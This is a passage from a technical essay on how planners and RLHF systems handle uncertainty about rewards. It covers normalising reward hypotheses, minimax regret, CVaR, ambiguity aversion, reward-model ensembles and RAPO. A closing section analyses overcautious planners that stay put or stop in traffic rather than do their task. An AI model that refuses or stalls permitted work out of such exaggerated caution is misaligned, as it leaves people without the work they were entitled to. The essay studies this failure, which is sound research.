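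Unit-norm weights remove the need to pick one feature. Brown and Niekum fixed the sum of the absolute weights at 1. Here, that means dividing the returns by 13, 16 and 28, and the plans selected by averaging and minimax regret stay the same. This method assumes that the total weight is equally important under every hypothesis, but the total depends on how the designer measures the features. If she counts unfamiliar ground in hundreds of cells, the lava weight becomes −2,200 and the divisor for that hypothesis becomes 2,206. The shortcut's loss under lava then almost disappears, and minimax regret selects the shortcut.

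Reward functions can also be scaled by a demonstrator's return. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward function from each of several experts and divide it by the absolute return of a policy that imitates that expert. They then learn how much weight to give each function by asking a person to compare trajectories. Without the division, one function's large values could let a single answer rule out much of the range of possible weights.

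When a person is trading off several goals that all matter to them, their comparisons show the exchange rate between those goals. Comparisons can't do this for reward hypotheses, which are competing accounts of what the person wants. Someone whose preferences match one hypothesis has no exchange rate between it and the others to report.

Dividing each hypothesis's rewards by its return for the training trip (8, 6 or 1) gives the known path an average of 0.65 and the shortcut 0.2, so the averaging robot switches to the known path. But if the training trip had taken five steps, its return under the lava hypothesis would have been 0, and the division would have been impossible. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's rewards also changes the divisor, so the result again depends on the zero point.

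*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) offers a more systematic approach called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn from one fixed distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. The bracket removes any potential shaping, so two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same canonical form. EPIC then correlates the canonical forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, so their scale doesn't affect the result.

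EPIC measures how similar two reward functions are. A planner could adapt its method to put reward hypotheses on a common scale, dividing each canonical reward by its standard deviation over a chosen distribution of transitions. This would assume that rewards vary equally under every hypothesis over that distribution. The more often lava appears in the distribution, the larger the lava hypothesis's standard deviation, and the less weight that hypothesis gets.

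### Scaling each hypothesis from 0 to 1

Range normalisation sets the best available return under each hypothesis to 1 and the worst to 0:

| Route | Harmless | Valuable | Lava | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Known path | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both choose the known path. They always agree after this normalisation because the best score under every hypothesis is 1, so regret is 1 minus the score. The policy with the highest minimum score therefore also has the smallest maximum regret. Shifting or rescaling a reward function no longer affects the choice, because the normalisation undoes the change.

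A drawback is that the scores depend on which options are available, including options that no sensible robot would choose. Suppose the robot could also reach the target in eight steps across two unfamiliar cells. With the original weights, this route returns 4 if the terrain is harmless, 12 if it is valuable and −47 if it is lava. It is never better than the shortcut, but it widens the range of returns under the lava hypothesis from 20 to 47, which raises the shortcut's score there from 0 to 0.57. The shortcut now has the highest minimum score, so adding a worse route makes the robot take the shortcut across the unfamiliar terrain.

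This new route does not affect minimax regret on the original returns, because it does not improve on the best return under any hypothesis. Range normalisation therefore adds a second kind of menu dependence to the one regret already has.

Variance normalisation divides each hypothesis's returns by their standard deviation across the options instead of by their range. Across the three original routes, the standard deviations are 3.7, 5.0 and 9.2, and minimax regret still selects the known path. Adding the eight-step route raises the lava hypothesis's standard deviation to 19.1, and the rule again switches to the shortcut. A designer can weight the options by how often a trusted policy uses them, as Liu and colleagues do when they fix the standard deviation under the reference policy. A bad route that this policy never takes then does not affect the unit, but the result depends on which policy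 the designer chooses.

### The same problem with moral theories

Philosophers face this problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives the example of halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. This would double total wellbeing, so doing it is wrong if only the average matters, and refusing is wrong if the total matters. Someone who wants to maximise expected value across both theories needs to know which mistake would be worse, but neither theory determines this. Several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are never or almost never possible.

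MacAskill and colleagues propose setting some statistic of each theory's values equal across theories. Earlier writers had suggested the range, but Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the distance from the average option to the worst one, or to the best. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour the variance, because they think it most plausibly gives every theory an "equal say". They formalise that idea in two ways and derive variance normalisation from reasonable axioms under both, while range normalisation follows under only one.

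They also distinguish narrow methods, which normalise within each decision, from broad ones, which normalise across all the decisions a person might face. Narrow methods can produce cycles of preference. When there are only two options, range or variance normalisation gives each theory the same gap between its better and worse option, so averaging becomes a vote weighted by probability. If three equally likely theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A broad method avoids this but needs a probability for every set of options that might arise. A robot would need a distribution over the environments and tasks it might be given after training.

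Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation and similar approaches can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person considers possible. A simple case with range normalisation shows how this can happen when a robot normalises each decision separately. Suppose two reward hypotheses are equally likely, and the robot makes this choice:

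| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −100 | 0 |

Option C stretches the range under hypothesis 1, so A's advantage over B there shrinks to 0.09, while B's advantage under hypothesis 2 is 1. The robot chooses B. It then faces a second choice with the two hypotheses swapped, and again chooses the option that returns 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Its total is 1 under each hypothesis, whereas choosing A and then A's counterpart would have given it 10 under each. A fixed exchange rate between the hypotheses would have prevented this particular mistake.

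*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about work with the same three philosophers, explains why some menu dependence is hard to avoid. If a method never selects an option that is worse than another under every function, and never lets a single function determine every choice, then irrelevant alternatives can affect its choices. The post concedes that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

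Equal influence is also harder to defend for reward hypotheses than for moral theories. Someone torn between two moral theories may want to treat them fairly, but a designer has no reason to treat reward hypotheses that way. If she believes that lava would destroy the robot and that the other two hypotheses differ only in a few minutes of travel time, she should want the lava hypothesis to dominate the comparison. Every method that equalises the spread would remove that difference in stakes. I think she would do better to fix the unit with an outcome whose value she understands under every hypothesis, such as a minute of delay, and normalise only when she has no such outcome.

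### Offsets in preference-trained reward models

Reward models for language models are trained on people's comparisons of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. This is harmless with a single reward model, because the language model chooses only among responses to a given prompt.

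It becomes a problem when a developer takes the minimum over several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that minimums and medians are meaningless if each model picks its own constant. For example, suppose two models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 14 |
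| Minimum | 3 | 2 |
| Model 1, centred | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 2, centred | −2 | 2 |
| Minimum after centring | −2 | −0.5 |

Model 1 happens to give lower scores than model 2, so the raw minimum for each response comes from model 1, and response P has the higher minimum. After we subtract each model's average score, response Q has the higher minimum. Q has the higher mean score with or without this subtraction, because an offset adds the same amount to both responses. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)² during training, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. Models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this correction.

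The offsets can be large. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and scored responses on a scale from 1 to 20. The average variance across the ten models was:

| Test set | Score of preferred response | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
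| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cut the variance by 44% for chat and 98% for reasoning. It would have doubled the variance if the models had made independent errors of similar size on the two responses. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from offsets, and on the reasoning prompts an unanchored minimum would mostly come from whichever model had the lowest offset.

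Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores can affect other rules besides the minimum. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and a penalty on variance from a single formula, −β log E[exp(−score/β)], where the expectation is over the reward models. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. At any finite β, models with low scores count for more, so these offsets affect every version except the plain mean.

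*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to anchor a reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out subtracts the average reward of the other sampled responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of all the responses sampled for a prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Another scheme gives "I don't know" a reward of zero, correct answers a positive reward and incorrect answers a negative one. This makes the zero point meaningful, but the developer still has to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer.

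GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the sampled responses' scores. This is a narrow form of variance normalisation, and its effect depends on which responses the language model samples. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best two are 0.9 standard deviations apart. Adding a fifth response that scores −20 reduces that gap to 0.1. As Kim and colleagues note, the division also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. When the standard deviation is 4, dividing the rewards by it is equivalent to making the penalty four times as strong.

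One method avoids choosing a zero point by interpreting people's preferences as judgements about regret, which does not change when a constant offset is added to every reward. Its proponents argue that this matters in practice because, with limited data, training with a large offset keeps the model to familiar responses, while a small offset can encourage unfamiliar ones.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret to guard against errors in the scores. For each prompt, an adversary can change the scores by a total of δ, and the language model is trained to minimise the largest regret the adversary can cause. Adding a constant to every response's score again has no effect, but the unit matters because δ is measured in it. For example, if two responses score 3 and 2 and δ is 4, the best policy gives the first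 response 62.5% of the time. Doubling both scores without doubling δ raises this to 75%.

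## Uncertainty about the reward and risk in the outcome

Suppose the robot has two new options. Option X is to cross a bridge to the target. The designer knows the reward for every outcome, but the bridge collapses in 5% of crossings, giving a return of −20. Otherwise the return is 10. Option Y always has the same outcome, in which the robot reaches the target and leaves tracks across a patch of unfamiliar plants, but the designer is uncertain about the reward. The return is −20 if the plants are somebody's crop, which has posterior probability 5%, and 10 otherwise. Both options have an expected return of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5.

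X has outcome risk, which is chance in what happens when the reward function is known. Y has none, but its reward is uncertain. CVaR can rate them very differently or exactly the same, depending on what it averages over:

| Measure | X (bridge) | Y (plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CVaR over reward hypotheses, worst 5% | 8.5 | −20 |
| CVaR over total reward, worst 5% | −20 | −20 |

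A return already averages over chance events, so X returns 8.5 under every hypothesis and the bridge's collapses never appear in the tail. Maximin over reward hypotheses gives the same figures, 8.5 and −20. A robot that plans by either rule will do a lot to avoid the plants but will cross the bridge with no extra caution about a collapse.

One reason a designer might want a planner to treat uncertainty about the reward differently from risk in the outcome is that the two add up differently over many robots. If a thousand robots each cross a different bridge, about 50 bridges collapse, and the total return is close to 8,500, with a standard deviation of about 200. If they all cross the plants instead, the total is 10,000 with probability 95% and −20,000 with probability 5%, because all thousand results depend on the same fact about what the designer wants. The robots may also get no warning,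 because damage to something the designer values may be harder to see than a collapse.

But disliking bad totals is enough to make anyone prefer the bridges. Preferring X for a single trip requires ambiguity aversion (a dislike of not knowing which probabilities or which reward function is right), not just a dislike of outcome risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's conditions in some situations, and that their behaviour there is still deliberate and orderly. In a version of his example that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, discuss, an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 10:

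| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Ellsberg's subject prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but also prefers a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". No probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse. The choices also break one of Savage's conditions, under which adding the same prize for yellow to both bets should not change the preference between them.

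The rule in the last column fits the choices. It is the maximin expected utility model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. In this model, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Here the probability of black is always 1/3 and the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Maximin over reward hypotheses is the same rule if we treat the true reward function as part of the state of the world and let each hypothesis contribute one distribution to the set.

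*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) separates an agent's information from its caution. When a single set of distributions represents both, an agent with a larger set than another may have less information, or it may have the same information and be more cautious. The sampled maximin planner had this problem, because drawing more reward functions from an unchanged posterior made it more cautious.

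Their model keeps a probability for each distribution and adds a curve, φ. For reward uncertainty it becomes

value of a policy = Σ pᵢ φ(return under hypothesis i)

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of hypothesis i. If φ is a straight line, the agent simply averages. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as returns rise, the agent dislikes a spread of returns across hypotheses. Its attitude to outcome risk sits in a separate utility function, inside the return. Klibanoff and colleagues motivate the curve with the thought that a 20% guess that a particular expert is the best informed is a weaker kind of knowledge than a 20% chance in a lottery. The designer may likewise have measured the bridge's 5% over thousands of crossings and taken the 5% for the plants from her prior.

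With φ(x) = −exp(−αx)/α, the agent's aversion to ambiguity stays constant as returns rise. At α = 0.1, Y is worth as much as a guaranteed return of 3.3, while X is still worth 8.5. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

The model does not specify how the agent could learn which distribution is true. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the model from different axioms and studies a special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true distribution. A robot that sees only its training environment can't expect its data to reveal the true reward weight on lava.

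### An adversary who stays near the posterior

A designer who distrusts the posterior without wanting to throw it away can plan against an adversary who changes the probabilities at a price. Let rᵢ be a policy's return under hypothesis i. The adversary replaces the posterior p with probabilities q and pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

effective return = min over q of { Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) }

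This adversary changes the probabilities of reward hypotheses, whereas the adversary that corresponds to the KL penalty in RLHF changes the reward of actions that a reference policy rarely takes.

To solve the problem, define

Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) and q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = −β log Z − β log(q*ᵢ/pᵢ). If we substitute this for rᵢ, the expression in brackets becomes

−β log Z + β KL(q ‖ q*)

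The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when q = q*. The adversary therefore chooses q*, and

effective return = −β log Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β)

For Y with β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of −20 from 5% to 51%, and the effective return is 3.3. The smooth model gave the same figure with α = 0.1, and the two rules agree whenever α = 1/β. A logarithm preserves order, so ranking policies by effective return is the same as ranking them by the average of −exp(−r/β), which is an expected utility with a curved utility function. Planning for a worst case near one posterior is therefore mathematically a form of risk aversion, applied to the returns across hypotheses. In finance, the formula is called the entropic risk measure. A designer who adopts it for its robustness is also choosing how much a return of −20 counts compared with a return of 10.

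In the three-route example, the robot takes the shortcut if β is above about 14, takes the known path if β is between about 0.33 and 14, and stays put if β is lower. At β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of lava to 50% for the shortcut but only to 9% for the known path, where lava does little harm.

If the returns have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), so

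effective return = m − s²/(2β)

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

This is the formula that Hahami and colleagues use to unify the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty over several reward models. A high β makes it too expensive for the adversary to change the probabilities, and a β near zero lets it put all the probability on the lowest score. The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, which is exactly the Gaussian case with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions the variance penalty is only the start of a series:

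effective return = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The missing terms matter when a disaster is possible but rare. The shortcut has a mean of 8.0 and a variance of 42.4. At β = 10, the variance penalty gives it a value of 5.9, above the known path's 5.2, so the robot takes the shortcut. The full formula gives the shortcut 3.0, so the robot takes the known path. At β = 0.5, the variance penalty is too large. It gives the shortcut −34, although no hypothesis gives it less than −20. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same excessive penalty with ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response a high score and two flag it.

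A variance penalty can make the robot reject an option that cannot do harm. Suppose an option returns 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 99, so at β = 10 it scores about −4, and the robot prefers a certain return of 0. The full formula gives the option a small positive value.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small groups of reward models, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the terms beyond the variance. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is already about 71%. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest a tail measure such as CVaR.

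They also propose to set λ from the β that a developer already uses to keep a language model close to its starting version. This saves a parameter, but they note that λ and β have different roles and need not be equal. A developer may trust the reference policy a lot and the reward posterior very little. Their adversary picks new probabilities for every response, which makes the rule more pessimistic than if it picked them once for the whole policy. The per-step minimum in Lavaland has the same effect. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

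Uncertainty about the reward does not make an agent cautious by itself, as a second formula from Hahami and colleagues shows. They derive it from a common way of treating planning as inference, in which the agent infers which actions are probable given that it behaves optimally. The resulting formula, +β log Σ pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β), rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. At β = 10, it gives Y a value of 9.5 and X a value of 8.5.

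### Changing plans and avoiding information

Rules that treat X and Y differently can lead an agent to abandon its own plans. Suppose that the robot uses the effective return with β = 10, and that there is an even chance that somebody will call off its trip before it leaves, for a return of 0 under every hypothesis. Before it hears the news, each route's return under each hypothesis is half of what it was in the original table:

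| Route | Value before the news | Value once the trip is on |
|---|---|---|
| Known path | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Shortcut | 3.2 | 3.0 |

While the trip might still be cancelled, the robot plans to take the shortcut. When it learns that the trip is on, it switches to the known path, even though the news has nothing to do with lava. The chance of cancellation had made the robot less cautious by shrinking the differences between hypotheses.

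A robot that foresees this switch has a reason to avoid the information. It values the shortcut at 3.2 if it must fix its route now, but values its later choice at 2.6 if it waits for the information. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 of return to avoid finding out, whereas an agent that maximizes its average return never expects free information to make it worse off.

The designer could prevent the reversal by applying the curve to total reward after both the cancellation and the reward hypothesis are settled. The robot would then prefer the known path at both times. But it would also rate X and Y equally, and the designer chose the curve's original position to distinguish between them.

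CVaR over reward hypotheses passes this test, because halving every return halves the CVaR. It fails when the news is about the reward itself. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the designer doesn't mind which route it takes, in which case every route returns 10, and a 50% chance that the original table applies. With CVaR over the worst 20%, the shortcut scores 5.4 and the known path 4.4. If the designer then says that the route matters, the scores fall to 1.75 and 2.75, and the robot switches to the known path. Beforehand, it would give up as much as 1.0 of return to keep her from saying whether the route matters.

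Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the urn to make this case against ambiguity aversion in general. A person with maximin expected utility prefers to bet on "red or yellow". If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of red between 0 and 2/3, so she switches to black. If she doesn't foresee this switch, she may pay a small fee for the bet on "red or yellow" and end up with the payoffs of "black or yellow", which she could have had without the fee. If she does foresee it, she refuses to learn whether the ball is yellow.

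Sticking to the plan regardless causes a different problem. Suppose she can pay 3 in advance to raise the prize for yellow from 0 to 10. She pays, and if the ball turns out not to be yellow, she bets on red. If the price had been 4, she would not have paid, and in the same situation she would have bet on black. So her choice between red and black depends on money she can no longer recover.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's subjects make a mistake. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it makes sense to be wary of unknown odds. People carry this habit over to an urn that nobody can rig. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who correctly combined the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to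 it. Combining two stages of chance also makes X and Y equal.

In the studies reported in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995), people showed ambiguity aversion when they judged a clear and a vague prospect side by side, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they judged only one of them. A designer who looked at X and Y on different days might therefore not want the robot to treat them differently. But Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world, so a robot that lacks it will often act differently from people.

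### Rectangular beliefs and commitment

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts the examples but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. A theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what is still possible, or guarantee that agents carry out their plans, but no theory can fully do all three. On his view, the person who refuses to look at the ball is weighing the value of information, which is positive even under ambiguity, against the value of committing herself. He agrees that nobody should end up with an option that is worse in every state. Beyond that, he argues, if people still hold such preferences after thinking them through, whether a critic finds them embarrassing is only a matter of the critic's taste.

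Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the comparison between avoiding information and commitment, as when a smoker flushes away his cigarettes. The smoker does this because he can't reason away his craving, whereas an agent avoids information because of how it models uncertainty, which it is free to change.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the beliefs instead. They call a set of distributions rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for what the agent will learn next with another member's probabilities for what follows. When the set is rectangular, planning backwards gives the same policy as planning ahead. In the urn, the set is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is black, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. One distribution in the set has no red balls and another has no yellow ones, and combining them gives black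 a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows it is 1/3.

An agent can add such combinations until the set is rectangular, but it then guards against possibilities that it knows to be false. The per-step planner in Lavaland had the same drawback because it combined the worst weights from different samples. The alternative is to apply the theory only where the set is already rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this because an agent has to act on whatever information arrives.

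A robot can commit to a plan more easily than a person can, because its designer can calculate one policy at the start that covers every possible observation and have the robot follow it without recalculating. The linear programmes for maximin and CVaR already produce complete policies. With such a policy, free information cannot do harm by the robot's original measure, because the policy can be chosen not to depend on it. In the cancellation example, the committed robot takes the shortcut whether or not it receives the news early.

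However, commitment makes the robot's behaviour depend on when it planned. A second robot with the same posterior, table and remaining trip would take the known path if it planned after the news. The designer has to decide which moment counts as the start, and that moment moves whenever an update to the reward posterior leads to a new plan.

These objections do not rule out guarding against a bad posterior. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think caution is sound against someone who knows more or can change the odds. A planner that searches many policies for the highest learned reward is in a comparable position, because a policy may score highest due to an error in the reward model. If the posterior is exactly right, averaging already allows for this. If it is only roughly right, the search favours policies whose reward the posterior overestimates. The same reasoning applies to a bridge whose failure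 rate is estimated from a handful of crossings. If a designer is more cautious about Y than about X, the reason should be that she knows the 5% in Y less well, not that it concerns the reward.

### The risk of ending up worse than the reference policy

Banerjee and colleagues argue on different grounds for taking reward uncertainty into account. They define risk as the probability that an optimised policy's true expected reward is no higher than the reference policy's. The bridge's collapses would count only through their effect on its average reward, as they do under CVaR over reward hypotheses. This definition also treats falling slightly short of the reference policy the same as falling disastrously short.

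One analysis assumes that a trained reward model gives each response its true reward plus Gaussian noise, and that some responses have much noisier scores than others. In a simulated choice among three options, the worst option had the noisiest score, which happened to come out highest. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, a policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took the noise into account.

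Their theorem covers small changes to the reference policy. If the errors are independent, the safest direction of change gives each response a push of

(R − c) / σ²

where R is its observed reward, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is the average reward for the prompt, with each response weighted by 1/σ². A positive push makes a response more likely. Suppose three responses score 9, 6 and 5, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. The weighted average is about 5.7, and the pushes are 0.37, 0.32 and −0.68. The response that scored 9 gets hardly more encouragement than the one that scored 6.

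Dividing by the variance keeps the policy near the reference wherever the evidence is poor, whether the score is high or low. A variance penalty instead lowers the score of every uncertain response, so if the score was already low, the penalty moves the policy even further from the reference because of unreliable evidence. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, the theorem's method did worse than the reference in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for a method that ignored the noise. A weak variance penalty made little difference, and a strong one raised the risk of doing worse than the reference to between 20% and 33%.

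For language models, Banerjee and colleagues combine the new score with the usual KL limit on distance from the reference policy, and call the result Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO). They estimate the variances from an ensemble of reward models, and a separate reward model trained on human judgements stands in for the true reward. The probability of doing worse than the reference policy was:

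| Language model | Distance limit | Plain reward | Variance penalty | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The improvement is large for Qwen2.5-7B and, at the tight limit, negligible for Pythia-1.4B. The theorem doesn't strictly cover RAPO, because the KL limit measures distance differently. In an exact test on sets of 16 responses, with a reference policy that strongly favoured some of them, RAPO achieved only about half the possible reduction in risk. The noise model also assumes that reward models are right on average, and their disagreement does not reveal a mistake they all share.

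Nor do these results require any aversion to uncertainty. Suppose an agent's prior for each response has mean c and variance τ². After it observes the score R, its average estimate of the reward is

c + (R − c) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the noise is much larger than the prior variance, the second term is nearly proportional to (R − c)/σ², the push in the theorem. An agent that maximises expected reward would therefore discount noisy scores in almost the same way if it averaged over a proper posterior instead of taking the scores at face value. None of the methods in the language-model comparison averaged over a posterior, so the experiments can't show whether risk aversion would add anything to doing so.

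## When caution turns into inaction

In the three-route example, maximin keeps the robot at its starting point. That may be defensible when only one patch of ground is doubtful. In a realistic environment, though, almost every action involves something that training didn't cover, and a robot that treats each unfamiliar thing as a possible disaster soon has no acceptable actions left.

### How worst cases add up

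Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 for completing a route, and the route takes it past k features that never appeared in training, such as a new type of paving, a parked scooter and a ringing bell. The evidence has no bearing on their weights, so under the prior each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others. If the robot meets each feature once, then

return = 5 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

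lowest possible return = 5 − k

Every unfamiliar feature lowers the worst case by 1. If a fully familiar detour returns 3, the maximin robot switches to it once the direct route has three unfamiliar features. If there is no such detour and staying put returns 0, the robot still sets out past four features, is indifferent at five, and stays at home at six. The average return is 5 throughout, because each weight averages zero. If all values between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the figures are:

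| Unfamiliar features | Average return | Worst case | Average over the worst 5% | Chance of a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 | 2.1 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 10 | 5 | −5 | 1.3 | 0.25% |
| 25 | 5 | −20 | −0.9 | 4% |

With six features, the robot refuses a trip that has a 1 in 46,000 chance of turning out worse than staying at home. It refuses because a broad prior includes, for every unfamiliar feature, a hypothesis that the feature is terrible, and it includes one in which all six are. With an even broader prior, in which the weights could lie between −10 and 10, a single unfamiliar feature would keep the robot at home.

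Taking a separate minimum at each step has a similar effect even when the robot plans from a limited set of samples. If it draws 100 reward functions, the lowest total for the six-feature route under any one of them is typically about +1.5, so a robot that takes one minimum over the whole trajectory sets out. A robot that takes a minimum at each step combines the worst weights from different samples, which lowers the route's total to about −0.9, so it stays at home.

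Fixing the zero point at the starting state also favours inaction. Suppose the parcel may contain medicine, so that failing to deliver it carries a penalty of between 0 and 4, depending on the hypothesis. Staying at home then has a worst case of −4, and the robot will go past up to eight unfamiliar features. If the designer instead sets the return of staying at home to 0 under every hypothesis, the possible penalty for not delivering becomes an extra benefit of going. That benefit doesn't affect the maximin choice, because the worst case for going is now a hypothesis in which the parcel didn't matter, so the robot again stays at home when there are six unfamiliar features.

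### A pot of gold and a gridworld

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their risk-averse robot avoids potentially good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as lava. Maximin considers only the lowest possible reward weight of an unfamiliar object, so it treats an object whose weight lies between −1 and 1,000 the same as one whose weight lies between −1 and 0.

Brown and colleagues criticise worst-case planning on similar grounds. They describe a robot that completely avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. CVaR on its own has the same weakness, as in their example of the car that never merges.

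In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested cautious planners on 12-by-12 grids while a simulated person answered questions about the reward. Some planners used the lowest of 10 or 100 sampled rewards for each cell. Others used the average reward minus the variance, with the variance multiplied by 1 or 100. In the example routes shown for two of the most cautious settings, the lowest of 100 samples and the variance multiplied by 100, the robot stayed close to its starting point.

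The study also tested a planner that averaged over the same posterior. While the reward was still uncertain, the cautious planner earned much less true reward than this one. The gap closed abruptly once the answers had nearly determined the reward function. Of the four cautious settings, subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of reward and certainty, so a mild penalty lost less than a severe one. The example routes come from a single small grid, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

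Liampas uses the term "blindness to success" for planners that ignore their goal and remain in states they consider safe. He adds that a strong enough variance penalty could make an agent prefer a harmful action because its reward is certain. For example, suppose an agent considers two reward functions equally likely. The intended action returns 9 under one and 11 under the other, while a harmful action returns −50 under both. If the penalty is 100 times the variance, the intended action scores 10 − 100 = −90 and the harmful one still scores −50, so the agent chooses the harmful action even though it is worse under both reward functions.

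In experiments in 2003, Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. This earlier result, cited in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), concerns uncertainty about outcomes instead of rewards.

### When stopping is dangerous too

Doing nothing is safe in these examples, but it may not be for a car on a motorway. Suppose the car reaches an unfamiliar road surface and can either drive on or stop in its lane. Its training covered neither, so the reward weights for each patch of the surface and for standing in moving traffic could each be anywhere from −100 to 0. The posterior mean is −1 for a patch and −60 for standing in traffic. Completing the journey is worth 10.

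| Option | Average return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Drive over one patch | 9 | −90 |
| Drive over three patches | 7 | −290 |
| Stop in the lane | −60 | −100 |

With one patch ahead, the maximin car drives on, but only because the journey is worth 10. If the journey were worth nothing, both options would have a worst case of −100, and the car would be indifferent between an average loss of 1 and one of 60. With three patches ahead, it stops in moving traffic. Under maximin, the car in effect counts the unfamiliar things each option involves, and stopping involves only one. A hospital robot that has already lifted a patient halfway out of bed faces the same problem.

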